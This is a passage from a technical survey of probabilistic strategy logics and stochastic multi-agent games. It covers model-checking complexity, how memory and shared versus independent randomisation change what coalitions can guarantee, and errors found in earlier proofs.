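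The proof of the lower bound also has a gap. It assumes that if a randomised strategy succeeds with probability 1 in a system without chance, so does every deterministic strategy that uses only actions from its support. This can fail when an agent has no memory. Suppose a lock opens after someone presses A and then B, ignores wrong presses and gives no sign of progress. A memoryless agent will eventually open it by pressing buttons at random, but never by always pressing the same one. The assumption does hold if every run ends after a bounded number of moves, and the standard hard examples seem to meet this condition.

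Separate evidence suggests that randomisation makes the problem harder. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* reports results for deciding whether a target is reachable with a given probability under partial observation and bounded memory. This problem is NP-complete for deterministic strategies and complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃R) for randomised ones. ∃R is the class of problems reducible to deciding whether polynomial constraints have a real solution. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

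For PATL\*, Belardinelli and colleagues again guess the coalition's deterministic strategy and then apply a PSPACE algorithm to what remains. But what remains is an MDP, because the opponents still have choices and may use memory. As an earlier section noted, checking LTL on an MDP is complete for doubly exponential time. PATL\* model checking includes this problem when the coalition is empty, so it can't be in PSPACE. Trying every deterministic strategy for the coalition and running a standard MDP algorithm each time takes doubly exponential time, which matches the lower bound.

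The model-checking problem would be in PSPACE if the opponents also had to use deterministic memoryless strategies. The algorithm could then try every complete strategy profile in turn. Each profile would give a Markov chain, and checking an LTL formula on a Markov chain needs only polynomial memory.

### Chen and Lu's bound for full observation

Chen and Lu claimed in 2007 that PATL model checking is in NP ∩ coNP when all agents see the exact state. Brice and colleagues object that the proof translates LTL goals into parity goals, a standard automaton condition, and that this translation doesn't take polynomial time.

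The objection is decisive for PATL*, where the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal. It is weaker for PATL, because a goal with one temporal operator needs only a few automaton states. A better reason to doubt the bound for PATL involves the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. Brice and colleagues point out that games with simultaneous moves are at least as hard as this problem, so if PATL were in NP ∩ coNP, the problem would be too. Researchers have tried for decades, without success, to show that it is even in NP. The best upper bound that Brice and colleagues list for two-player reachability games is ∃R.

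### Thresholds at each step

Another way to reduce the computation is to change the property being checked. Zhang and colleagues study a logic in which each probability bound applies to a single step. For example, a formula can state that at every step, a coalition can stay in a safe region at the next step with probability at least 0.9. Their algorithm checks each step by solving only a one-shot game, which is a linear programming problem.

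Model checking for this logic is in UP ∩ co-UP, where UP is the class of NP problems where each "yes" answer has exactly one certificate. The logic can't replace PATL, because each can express properties that the other can't. A probability of at least 0.9 at each step guarantees a probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, over ten steps.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Berthon and colleagues instead require a guarantee that holds even if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose each probability in the river model may be off by up to 0.05. Starting from normal water, one company acting alone can then guarantee high water at the next step with probability only 0.45, so the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.5 X high fails in some versions of the model. Both companies together can still guarantee high water with probability 0.95.

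For deterministic coalition strategies with bounded memory, Berthon and colleagues place model checking for this robust version of PATL in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can check. The same bound applies if the errors depend on a fixed number of unknown parameters. If the number of parameters is not fixed and strategies are randomised, they place the problem in Σ₃ᴿ, the class of real-arithmetic sentences with three blocks of quantifiers, the first of which is "there is".

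The February 2026 paper proves no matching lower bounds. It describes several failed attempts to show that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard and notes that hardness proofs for classes such as Σ₃ᴿ are especially difficult.

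## What is lost by allowing only memoryless strategies?

The algorithms described so far work only if strategies are memoryless or have a fixed number of memory modes. Without such a limit, PSL is undecidable, and *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* notes that this is true even for a single agent with deterministic finite-memory strategies. It remains undecidable even for sentences of the form ∃x.φ, where φ contains only atomic propositions, "not", "or", and comparisons of the form P[x](F φ′) > c or P[x](F φ′) = c.

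Allowing only memoryless strategies makes the verification problem solvable, but the result can be wrong for agents that remember. A coalition can appear weaker or stronger than it is, depending on which agents are restricted.

### Why memory makes the problem undecidable

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved the underlying result in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* by making a strategy simulate a counter machine, a program with two counters that hold whole numbers. Its instructions can add 1 to a counter, or subtract 1 if the counter isn't zero, and then jump to another instruction. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide whether a given one ever halts.

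In the MDP they construct, the agent has to write out the machine's computation step by step. It records a number I by choosing "again" I times and then "stop". After each "again", the system offers another choice only with probability 1/2, so a run reaches the end of the record with a probability proportional to 2^−I. The number has become a probability, which a formula can test. In a simplified version of the proof, Brázdil and colleagues label some states so that, for two successive records I and J, a run visits a labelled state with probability

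1/2 + 2^−(I+4) − 2^−(J+4).

This is 1/2 exactly when I = J. It would also be 1/2 if the agent said "again" forever in both records, so another clause requires each record to have a reachable end. Different labels test whether J is I + 1 or I − 1. The complete formula requires that every record follows correctly from the one before and that the halting instruction is reachable. Some strategy satisfies it exactly when the machine halts.

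A deterministic memoryless strategy can't be used for this because it makes the same choice whenever it returns to a state, so it chooses "again" either zero times or forever. A strategy with finite memory is enough for a machine that halts, since the counters stay bounded, but the amount of memory depends on the machine. A program can therefore try all finite-memory strategies in turn and will eventually find one that works, if there is one. If there is none, it searches forever. With unlimited memory, no program can find every "yes" answer, even if it is allowed to search forever when the answer is "no".

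The proof relies on comparing a probability with a number strictly between 0 and 1. Brázdil and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for deterministic strategies when goals can state only that something eventually happens with probability 1 or with positive probability, or always holds with probability 1. The proof also requires a single strategy to meet all the nested conditions at once. They point out that the related problem in which each nested operator chooses its own strategies, as in PATL, is decidable for turn-based games. Song, Feng and Zhang found another decidable case, co-safe goals, which can be confirmed from a finite part of the system's behaviour. These include goals that something eventually happens, but not the goal that every record is correct.

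PATL itself becomes undecidable when agents have unlimited memory and see only part of the state, as Berthon and colleagues recall from earlier work. This is true even for a single agent that observes nothing, so that a deterministic strategy is just a sequence of actions. No algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence reaches a target with probability greater than d. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) adds that the problem remains undecidable when only finite-memory strategies are allowed. If a strategy reaches the target with probability above d, it already does so within some finite number of steps, and the agent needs to remember only those steps. To make the problem decidable, one has to fix the amount of memory in advance.

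### What one bit of memory can do

Suppose that an agent in state s has two actions. One visits state a and returns to s, and the other moves to state b and stays there forever. The agent's goal is to visit both states, F a ∧ F b. A memoryless strategy chooses a with the same probability p every time the agent is in s. If p is below 1, the agent eventually enters b, and it achieves the goal only if its first choice was a, which has probability p. If p = 1, the agent never reaches b, so the probability of achieving the goal is 0.

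| p | Probability of F a ∧ F b |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 |

A memoryless agent can achieve the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but never exactly 1. It also takes longer, since with p = 0.99 it visits a 99 times on average before moving on. An agent with one bit of memory achieves the goal with probability 1 by visiting a once, remembering that it has done so, and going to b.

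The sentence ∃x. P[x](F a ∧ F b) ≥ 0.99 is therefore true with or without memory, but if "≥ 0.99" is replaced by "= 1", it is true only with memory. For every memoryless strategy there is a better memoryless one, so the agent has no best response, and under memoryless PSL this one-agent game has no Nash equilibrium. It does have an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

The loss can be much larger than this. Suppose that the two river companies start from normal water and want exactly two high steps followed by a drop, X (high ∧ X (high ∧ X ¬high)). With memory they can treat normal water, treat high water once and then discharge, which succeeds with probability 1. Without memory, high water stays high with the same probability s at both steps. The goal then has probability at most s(1 − s), which is never more than 1/4. For k high steps before the drop, the best memoryless profile achieves

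(k − 1)^(k−1) / k^k,

or about 0.148 for k = 3 and 0.039 for k = 10, while companies that can count to k still achieve 1.

For some goals, no finite memory is enough. Brázdil and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. Both succeed with probability 3/4. Failure in the risky gamble stops the game for good, while failure in the safe one has no such effect. The agent wants a positive probability of never stopping while always still being able to stop:

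P[x](G (¬stop ∧ P[x](F stop) > 0)) > 0.

An agent with unlimited memory can keep a score of successes minus failures and take the risky gamble only when the score is zero. The score tends to rise, so the game stops with probability only 1/3, although stopping always remains possible. An agent with finite memory can't keep an unbounded score. Under its strategy, whenever the game can still stop, it has at least some fixed chance of stopping within a bounded number of rounds. With probability 1, the game therefore either stops or reaches a point from which it can't stop.

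### When does the coalition lose nothing?

A coalition that sees the exact state loses nothing by using only memoryless strategies to reach a target. If it can exceed a given probability of reaching the target, some memoryless profile does so too, and the earlier encoding with discounting relied on this fact. Brice and colleagues prove the same for reaching the target with probability 1. These results also hold for "until" goals, because one can turn the states where the goal has failed into dead ends.

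Allowing only memoryless strategies can lower an agent's chance of success when it cannot fully observe the state. Suppose the earlier lock, which opens after A and then B without showing any progress, jams after any wrong press. A memoryless agent presses A with the same probability p both times, so it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. An agent that remembers its first press can always succeed.

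Avoiding a bad state can also require memory, even with full observation. Brice and colleagues recall that a player may need infinite memory to stay safe with positive probability. Suppose a regulator can inspect a company only once, and the company wants to dump waste once without getting caught. Each day, the company decides whether to dump and, at the same time, the regulator decides whether to inspect. If the inspection comes on a day without dumping, the company can safely dump afterwards.

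A memoryless regulator inspects with the same probability q every day. If q is positive, the company waits for the inspection, which comes with probability 1, and then dumps. If q = 0, it dumps at once. Either way it is certain to get away with it. A regulator that counts the days can inspect on day n with probability 1/(n + 1)². If the company waits forever, no inspection ever comes with probability

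(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

and the company never gets to dump. If it instead dumps before an inspection, it has a positive chance of choosing the wrong day. The formula ⟨⟨regulator⟩⟩>0 G ¬away, where *away* means that the company has got away with dumping, is thus true with memory and false without it. The practical gain is small, though, because the company can make its risk as low as it likes by waiting longer.

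### When do memoryless opponents make a coalition look stronger?

When a coalition uses a memoryless strategy, its opponents face an MDP. Memory can help them only if their goal is more complex than a single "next" or "until", and even then they need only track the state of a deterministic Rabin automaton for that goal.

Now suppose the first company wants to prevent the pattern of two high steps and a drop, while its neighbour wants to cause it. The table shows how low the first company can keep the probability of the pattern, starting from normal water, if it has to commit to its strategy first.

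| First company | Memoryless neighbour | Neighbour with memory |
|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 3/32, about 0.094 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| with memory | 3/128, about 0.023 | 3/32, about 0.094 |

In every case the first company discharges into normal water, so the river becomes high with probability at most 1/2. If that company has no memory, it does best by always treating in high water. A memoryless neighbour then does best by always discharging into high water, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/32. A neighbour with memory treats at the first high step, so the water is certain to stay high, and discharges at the second. This gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 1/8.

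The sentence "the first company can keep the pattern at or below 0.1" is true in memoryless PSL but false under the PATL* semantics of Belardinelli and colleagues, which gives opponents unlimited memory. The memoryless answer is too optimistic if the neighbour can count to two.

Nash equilibria have the same weakness, because an agent considering a deviation also faces an MDP. Suppose that both companies want the pattern and treat normal water. In high water, the first company treats with probability 2/3 and the second discharges. High water then stays high with probability 1/2, so the pattern has probability 1/4. No memoryless deviation improves on this, so the profile counts as an equilibrium in memoryless PSL. But the first company could raise the probability to 3/4 by treating at the first high step and discharging at the second.

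If each agent's payoff is the probability of a single "next" or "until" goal, this can't happen, and a memoryless equilibrium remains an equilibrium even if agents can deviate to strategies with memory. Neither result is guaranteed for weighted sums of such goals. In the example with a and b, the agent can achieve either goal with certainty without memory, but not both. If its payoff is P[x](F a) + P[x](F b), a memoryless strategy earns 1 + p when p is below 1 and only 1 when p = 1, whereas a strategy with one bit of memory earns 2.

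One can still test a memoryless profile against deviations with memory. For each agent, fixing the other agents' strategies gives an MDP. One combines this MDP with automata for all the agent's goals and computes the agent's highest expected payoff. If no agent's maximum exceeds its payoff under the profile, the profile is an equilibrium among all strategies.

### Can a coalition need memory because its opponent has none?

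An opponent without memory is predictable in a way that a team with memory can exploit. Brice and colleagues show that memory can help against such an opponent even when the goal is to reach a target, where it is useless against an unrestricted opponent. They motivate the study of memoryless opponents with environments that are fixed but unknown random processes.

In their example, two team members and an opponent each choose a or b. The team wins if all three choices match and otherwise loses for good. One team member can also choose "wait". If that member waits, the state shows what the opponent chose, and the game returns to the start.

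Without memory, the team members choose a with fixed probabilities p₁ and p₂ when they finally play. The opponent can reply with whichever letter the team is less likely to match, so the team wins with probability at most the smaller of p₁p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The team does best by tossing fair coins, which guarantees a winning probability of 1/4.

With memory, they wait once and then both copy the opponent's last choice. If the opponent chooses a with probability r each time, it repeats itself with probability

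r² + (1 − r)²,

which is at least 1/2. Waiting longer would help them to estimate r and exploit a biased opponent, but it can't raise the guarantee, because an opponent that tosses a fair coin matches any plan with probability at most 1/2.

The gain comes from coordination. A single player choosing for both members could secure 1/2 without memory by tossing one coin, and the team can use the opponent's past choice as this shared coin. An opponent with memory would see the same signal and choose the other letter, which brings the guarantee back to 1/4. Memoryless PSL also gives 1/4 because it takes away everyone's memory. That value is too pessimistic if the team can remember and its environment is memoryless.

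### Bounded memory

Adding the agent's mode to the system's state, as in the earlier chain for finite memory, turns a strategy with b modes into a memoryless one. The agent then chooses its next mode along with its action. Other agents can't see the mode directly, so a system with full observation becomes one with partial observation. Berthon and colleagues point out that their complexity bounds are the same for memoryless and bounded-memory strategies.

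The number of strategies still grows quickly with the number of modes, b. A company with a deterministic strategy chooses one of two actions and one of b next modes for each of the 3b pairs of river state and mode. This gives (2b)^(3b) strategies, or 8 for one mode, 4,096 for two and about ten million for three.

A positive answer for some b shows that the coalition can achieve its goal, but a negative answer shows only that b modes are too few. For PSL in general, no algorithm can compute a large enough b from the system and the sentence. If one could, checking all strategies up to that size would decide finite-memory PSL, which is undecidable.

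For one agent with partial observation that wants to reach a target, *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* collects these results:

| Question | Unlimited memory | Memory with a fixed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Can it succeed with probability 1? | needs exponential time | NP-complete |
| Can it succeed with a given probability? | undecidable | NP-complete if deterministic, ∃R-complete if randomised |

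Another way to bound memory is to let an agent recall only the last k states. As noted earlier, this is weaker than using modes. Berthon and colleagues prove it with a small MDP. A run first visits a blue or a red state at random and then waits in a neutral state for an unpredictable time. Finally the agent chooses to stay in a blue state or a red state forever. The goal is that any colour seen once must recur forever:

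G ((blue → G F blue) ∧ (red → G F red)).

Two modes are enough, one for each colour. An agent that recalls the last k states forgets the colour if the wait is too long, and then has to make the same choice whichever colour it saw. If the colours are equally likely and the wait ends with probability 1/2 at each step, an agent that recalls the last ten states fails with probability 1/512. A larger k reduces this probability, but never to 0.

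### Natural strategies

Counting modes isn't always a good measure of how hard a strategy is to follow. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* instead describes strategies as ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action or a distribution over actions. The agent uses the first rule whose condition fits. In the memoryless version, conditions are Boolean combinations of the propositions true in the current state. With recall, they are regular expressions, which describe patterns in the history. The river strategy "treat until the water has been high twice in a row, then discharge for ever" needs two rules:

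1. (⊤\* · high · high · ⊤\*, discharge)
2. (⊤\*, treat)

Here ⊤ matches any state, the asterisk allows any number of repetitions, and the dots join consecutive parts. The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. These two have eleven, counting the dots.

The paper's main example is an electronic voting system, where a strategy is of little use if it is too complicated for voters. The formula ⟨⟨v⟩⟩ₖ≥0.9 F (sigOk ∨ sigFail) means that voter v has a strategy of complexity at most k that gets a result from checking the signature on their vote with probability at least 0.9. Another formula means that no strategy of complexity at most k has a probability of 0.5 or more of giving the voter an unshredded receipt, which could help them sell their vote. The bound on complexity makes sense for ordinary voters but weakens the second guarantee, since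 someone with a computer might follow a more complex strategy.

A short rule can replace a large machine. For example, "Discharge if the water was high exactly ten steps ago" can be written with a condition of only a few dozen symbols. If high water can come and go freely, a deterministic machine needs 1,024 modes to follow the same rule, for the same reason that the automata described earlier are large.

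The paper gives these bounds for model checking:

| Logic | Deterministic coalition strategies | Randomised strategies |
|---|---|---|
| PATL with natural strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| PATL* with natural strategies | in nondeterministic doubly exponential time | in triply exponential space |

The proofs don't fully support the first entry. The only lower bound they establish is NP-hardness. The proof of the upper bound guesses the coalition's rules and checks the remaining MDP, which it assumes has polynomial size. This works for memoryless rules, but with recall the MDP has to track the regular expressions, and the automaton that does so can be exponentially larger than the rules.

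The bound for PATL* with deterministic strategies can be improved to doubly exponential time, because an algorithm can try every list of rules up to the permitted complexity instead of guessing one. For strategies with recall, this matches the paper's lower bound, so the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

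## Does it matter whether team members randomise independently?

Two team members who share a coin can both go left on heads and both go right on tails. No strategy profile produces this behaviour, because under a profile the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. So if the agents sometimes both go left and sometimes both go right, they must also sometimes go different ways.

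The PATL results about the river don't depend on whether team members randomise independently. A company acting alone has nobody to coordinate with, and the two companies together have no opponent, so they can do as well with a deterministic strategy as with any other. Independence makes a difference when a team of at least two agents faces an opponent.

### Two robots and a sliding door

Brice and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* with two robots that have to move an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes the object left or right, and at the same time an opponent opens the left or the right side. If the robots push in different directions, the object breaks and they fail permanently. If both push towards the open side, they succeed. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again.

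Suppose the robots share a coin that the opponent can't see. They toss it at each step, and both push left if it lands heads and right if it lands tails. The object never breaks, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so the robots eventually succeed with probability 1. The coin has to be hidden, because an opponent who saw it could always open the other side.

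Now suppose that the robots randomise independently and push left with probabilities p and q. If the opponent always opens the left side, an attempt succeeds with probability pq and leads to another attempt with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The probability of eventual success is therefore

pq / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If the opponent always opens the right side, the mirror image applies:

(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

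With p = q = 1/2, both expressions equal (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. No other choice guarantees more. If p or q is 0, the robots never succeed against an opponent who always opens the left side. Otherwise, the reciprocal of the first expression is 1/p + 1/q − 1. If p + q ≤ 1, then 1/p + 1/q is at least 4, so the first expression is at most 1/3. If p + q ≥ 1, the same argument with 1 − p and 1 − q shows that the second is at most 1/3.

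The loss grows with the size of the team. If n robots all have to push the same way, a shared coin still guarantees 1, but the best independent strategies guarantee only 1/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 1/7 for three robots and 1/1,023 for ten.

### Who commits first?

The value 1/3 depends on the robots committing to their strategies before the opponent does. If the opponent commits first, the robots know at each step which side is more likely to be open. Both push towards that side, so the object never breaks and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2. They therefore eventually succeed with probability 1 without needing to randomise.

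In a game between two single players, the order of commitment doesn't affect the value, provided both may randomise. This result requires that any two strategies can be mixed into a third. Two robots that randomise independently can't play an even mixture of "both left" and "both right". They can if they share a coin, and their value is then 1 whichever side commits first. Brice and colleagues make the team commit first, as PATL does.

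There are also cases between full sharing and none. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, study a one-shot game in which three team members and an opponent each say "heads" or "tails", and the team wins if all four agree. The team's guarantee depends on who shares hidden randomness:

| Shared randomness | Guaranteed probability of winning |
|---|---|
| none | 1/8 |
| one pair of members | 1/4 |
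| each pair separately | about 0.278 |
| all three members | 1/2 |

In the third case, each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1, so each member sees two of the three numbers. The best strategy is for each member to say "heads" if both numbers they see are at least some threshold α, and "tails" otherwise. All three members say "heads" if all the numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say "tails" if at least two of the numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The opponent will choose whichever outcome is less likely, so the team makes the two probabilities equal. This gives α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, so α is about 0.347 and the team wins with probability about 0.278.

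### What PATL and PSL assume

Chen and Lu define a coalition strategy in PATL as a separate randomised strategy for each member. By this definition, the formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≥0.9 F goal is false for the two robots. But their model-checking algorithm replaces the coalition with a single player whose actions are the coalition's joint actions. That player can choose "both left" and "both right" with probability 1/2 each, so the algorithm would evaluate the formula as true.

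Chen and Lu justify the replacement by remarking that any coalition strategy decomposes into a strategy for each member. This is true of deterministic strategies but not of randomised ones. Their proof also uses determinacy, the theorem that the order of commitment doesn't affect the value. The robot example shows that determinacy can fail when team members randomise independently.

Brice and colleagues point out this mismatch in a footnote and suggest it may have been unintentional. They add that it persists in later work, where the results all seem to assume shared randomness but only some of the definitions do.

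One result they name concerns PAMC, a logic in which each probability bound applies to a single step. *Probabilistic Alternating-Time µ-Calculus* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines its semantics by multiplying the members' individual probabilities, but its algorithm checks each step by linear programming. This works if the unknowns are the probabilities of joint actions. When members randomise independently, however, those probabilities are products of the members' individual probabilities, so the constraints are no longer linear. The later logic of Zhang and colleagues, described above, also uses linear programming at each step, so its UP ∩ co-UP bound also requires coalitions that share randomness.

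Several other results are safe:

- Results about deterministic coalition strategies, such as the Δ₂ᴾ bound for PATL with partial observation, involve no random choices by the coalition.
- Stochastic Game Logic and the original rPATL concern turn-based games, which have no simultaneous choices to correlate.
- The real-arithmetic method for randomised memoryless strategies can give each agent its own variables and multiply them, which is exactly independent randomisation.

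PSL has no such ambiguity, because *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* defines a profile as the product of the agents' separate distributions. To describe robots that share a coin, one has to change the model, either by merging the robots into one agent or by adding to the state a random bit that the robots can observe and the opponent can't.

### Why memoryless strategies are enough to beat a threshold

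A team that can exceed a given probability of reaching a target can do so without memory, so the 1/3 limit also applies to robots that remember every earlier attempt.

Brice and colleagues prove this with value iteration. The method starts by giving target states the value 1 and all other states the value 0. In each round, the new value of a state is the highest expected value of the next state that the team can guarantee, using the values from the previous round. For the robots, the values of the starting state are

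0, 1/4, 5/16, 21/64, …,

where each is a quarter of 1 plus the previous one. They converge to 1/3. Brice and colleagues show that in every such game the values converge to the best probability that the team can guarantee.

A team can fail to achieve the limiting values even if, in each state, it plays distributions that preserve them. Once the starting state has the value 1/3, for example, always pushing left seems as good as tossing coins. If the opponent opens the right side, the robots return to a state with value 1/3, so they appear to have lost nothing. But if the robots always push left and the opponent always opens the right side, the robots never succeed.

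To avoid such strategies, the proof stops after a large number of rounds n and gives each state a rank, the first round in which the state reached its round-n value. The team then plays the distributions that produced that value. On average, the value never falls from one step to the next. Whenever the run stays at the same positive value, the rank must fall, which can't continue forever. So with probability 1 the run ends either in the target or among states with value 0. The team therefore reaches the target with probability at least the starting state's value in round n, which is as close to the limit as one likes if n is large enough.

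Together with the earlier discounting method, this result places the threshold problem in ∃R.

### The clique reduction

Brice and colleagues also prove that the threshold problem is NP-hard, even with two team members, one opponent and three states. They do this by a reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another.

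The game resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The team claims to know a clique with its vertices numbered from 1 to k. At each step, the opponent picks two numbers i and j, which may be equal. At the same time, each team member names a number and a vertex. If the first member's number isn't i or the second's isn't j, the step counts for nothing and they all play again. If both numbers match, the opponent checks the vertices:

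- If i = j, the members must have named the same vertex.
- If i ≠ j, they must have named two vertices joined by an edge.

The team reaches the target if it passes and a trap if it fails.

If the graph has a clique of size k, the members agree in advance how to number its vertices. Each picks a number at random and names the corresponding vertex. Their numbers match the opponent's with probability 1/k² at each step, and they always pass the check, so they win with probability 1.

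Conversely, suppose that the team can win with probability above 3/4. We may assume its strategies are memoryless. Each member must use every number with positive probability, or the opponent could keep asking for a missing number and the game would never end. Suppose the opponent always asks both members for number j. If one member has no vertex that it names more than half the time for j, the two members agree with probability at most 1/2. So for every number, each member has a favourite vertex that it names with probability above 1/2.

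The two members must also have the same favourite for j. Otherwise they would name their different favourites with probability above 1/4 and lose. For the same reason, an edge must join the favourites for any two different numbers. The k favourites therefore form a clique.

Shared randomness would make this test useless. In any graph with at least one edge, the members could secretly draw a pair of numbers together and choose two vertices that pass the check for that pair. They would never be caught, and their numbers would eventually match the opponent's.

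The same game shows that PAMC's complexity bound fails for its printed definition unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Suppose the team must win in a single step with probability at least 1/k². There are k² pairs of numbers, and the probabilities that the members choose each pair sum to 1. To reach 1/k² against every question, the team must choose each pair with probability exactly 1/k² and always pass. This is possible only if the graph has a clique. Checking a single "next" goal with independent randomness is therefore NP-hard. PAMC's bound, UP ∩ co-UP, lies inside NP ∩ coNP, which can contain an NP-hard problem only if NP = coNP. The same argument applies to Chen and Lu's bound for PATL under their definition of a coalition strategy.

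The exact complexity of the threshold problem is unknown. It lies between NP and ∃R, and the earlier lower bound from the square-root-sum problem also applies.

### Winning with probability 1, or almost

Deciding whether a team can reach the target with probability exactly 1 is NP-complete. The same clique game shows that it is NP-hard, since the team either wins with probability 1 or can't guarantee more than 3/4. According to a later paper by the same group, *Information Flow in Concurrent Games* (de Alfaro and Faella, 2003) had already established NP-completeness.

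Memoryless strategies are enough here too, but this needs its own proof, because a team that can beat every threshold below 1 may still be unable to win with probability 1. Let W be the set of states from which the team can win with probability 1. Target states have rank 0. Any other state in W has rank k + 1, where k is the smallest number for which the team can choose its move so that, whatever the opponent does, play is certain to stay in W and has a positive probability of moving to a state of rank k or lower next. If the team plays this way in every state, its probability of reaching the target within a bounded number of steps is always at least some fixed positive number. If it misses, it is still in W and can try again.

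This argument depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. A certificate needs to list only the states in W, their ranks and the actions that each member sometimes uses. An algorithm can check this list in polynomial time.

*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, gives an example in which a team can make its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes but never equal to 1. A team of two robots must get one robot through a guarded door. At each step, each robot crosses or hides while the opponent scans one of them. The team wins if exactly one robot crosses and the opponent is scanning the other. If the opponent scans the robot that crosses alone, the team can try again. If both robots cross at once, they collide in the doorway and the team loses.

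Let each robot cross with probability ε. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the team wins at a given step with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses with probability ε². It therefore eventually wins with probability

ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the team wins with probability 0.99 but takes 100 steps on average to finish. It can't guarantee a win with probability 1. To rule out a collision, at most one robot could have a positive probability of crossing at each step, and the opponent would scan that robot. If the robots use a shared coin to decide who crosses, they win with probability 1.

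The follow-up proves that deciding whether a team can get its probability of winning arbitrarily close to 1 is also NP-complete. The proof treats ε as infinitely small and writes each action's probability as a power of ε, so only the exponents matter. In the guarded door game, the probability of winning at a given step is of order ε and the probability of losing is of order ε², so the team almost always wins first. A certificate lists these exponents and one reply by the opponent. The difficult part is to show that an algorithm can check this one reply in polynomial time and so rule out all the others, of which there may be exponentially many.

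For safety goals, where the team has to avoid bad states forever, a team that can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also succeed with probability exactly 1. Deciding whether it can do so takes only polynomial time.

### Individually Randomised ATL

Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL), which Brice and colleagues introduced in the first paper, makes the assumption about randomness part of the formula. Each coalition operator has a label, "sh" for shared or "ind" for independent, and a winning condition. The condition can be a probability bound, > t or ≥ t, or one of three words. "Sure" means that every possible run satisfies the goal, "almost" that the goal has probability 1, and "limit" that the team can bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1. The two door games satisfy different formulas:

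| Formula | Sliding door | Guarded door |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ˢʰ_almost F goal | true | true |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ⁱⁿᵈ_almost F goal | false | false |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ⁱⁿᵈ_limit F goal | false | true |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ⁱⁿᵈ_>0.3 F goal | true | true |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ⁱⁿᵈ_>0.4 F goal | false | true |

The first paper shows that model checking is in PSPACE for formulas that contain no independent operator with the condition "limit", with a bound ≥ t, or with both a bound > t and "always". The algorithm works from the innermost operators outwards and solves a team reachability problem for each "until".

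Its treatment of "next" contains a slip. To check X φ in a state s, it makes all the other states absorbing and tests whether the team can reach a state where φ holds. If the system can stay in s, the team gets further attempts. For the sliding door, this method gives X goal a value of 1/3, but the robots can guarantee only 1/4 in one step. It would therefore wrongly accept the bound > 0.3. The error can be corrected by starting from a separate copy of s and making all the original states absorbing.

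The follow-up removes the first restriction by showing that model checking IRATL with only the conditions "sure", "almost" and "limit" is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, even for teams of two in systems without chance. The restriction on ≥ t is also broader than necessary, since an existential sentence of real arithmetic can directly express a bound ≥ t on a single "next" step.

Safety with a threshold is harder because even a single player may need infinite memory to stay safe with positive probability, as the example of the regulator and the company showed. When each side is a single player, an algorithm can avoid this difficulty by computing what the opponent can achieve instead, since it doesn't matter which player commits to a strategy first. The order does matter for a team that randomises independently, and Brice and colleagues leave that case open.

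## Can the checks be run in practice?

The checks can be run for some questions. Existing software handles games with millions of states if the goal is to reach a target and each coalition acts as a single player. The limit is far lower when coalition members randomise independently, and there seems to be no working model checker for full PSL.

The most direct method is to write the whole question as a sentence of real arithmetic and give it to a general-purpose solver. Brice and colleagues tried this for team reachability with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and numerical constraints. They tested 16 games, each with independent and with shared randomness, and allowed ten minutes per run. Only one of the 32 runs finished, and it used shared randomness. Z3 ran out of time even on a game with five states and 135 transitions.

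### Value iteration

The direct encoding puts the unknowns for every state into one large problem. Value iteration, which the previous section used in a proof, breaks it into many small ones. In each round, the new value of a state s is the largest v for which the team members have distributions σ₁, …, σₖ such that, for every opponent action b,

Σₐ σ₁(a₁) × … × σₖ(aₖ) · Σ_w δ(s, (a, b))(w) · g(w) ≥ v,

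where a ranges over the team's joint actions and g(w) is the value of w from the previous round.

After n rounds, a state's value is a probability of reaching the target within n steps that the team can guarantee. To achieve it, the team plays the distributions from round n first, then those from round n − 1, and so on. Extra steps can only help, so the computation can stop after any round and still give a lower bound on what the team can guarantee with unlimited time.

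For example, suppose the first river company starts from normal water and its goal is two highs in a row before any low. Adding the four-state automaton to the model turns this into a reachability goal with "done" as the target. The company's value is 0.375 after two rounds, about 0.422 after four and 0.428 after six, approaching 3/7 from below.

Because the team members randomise independently, the small problems in each round aren't linear programs. Brice and colleagues compare three ways to solve them:

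- The exact method gives each small problem to Z3.
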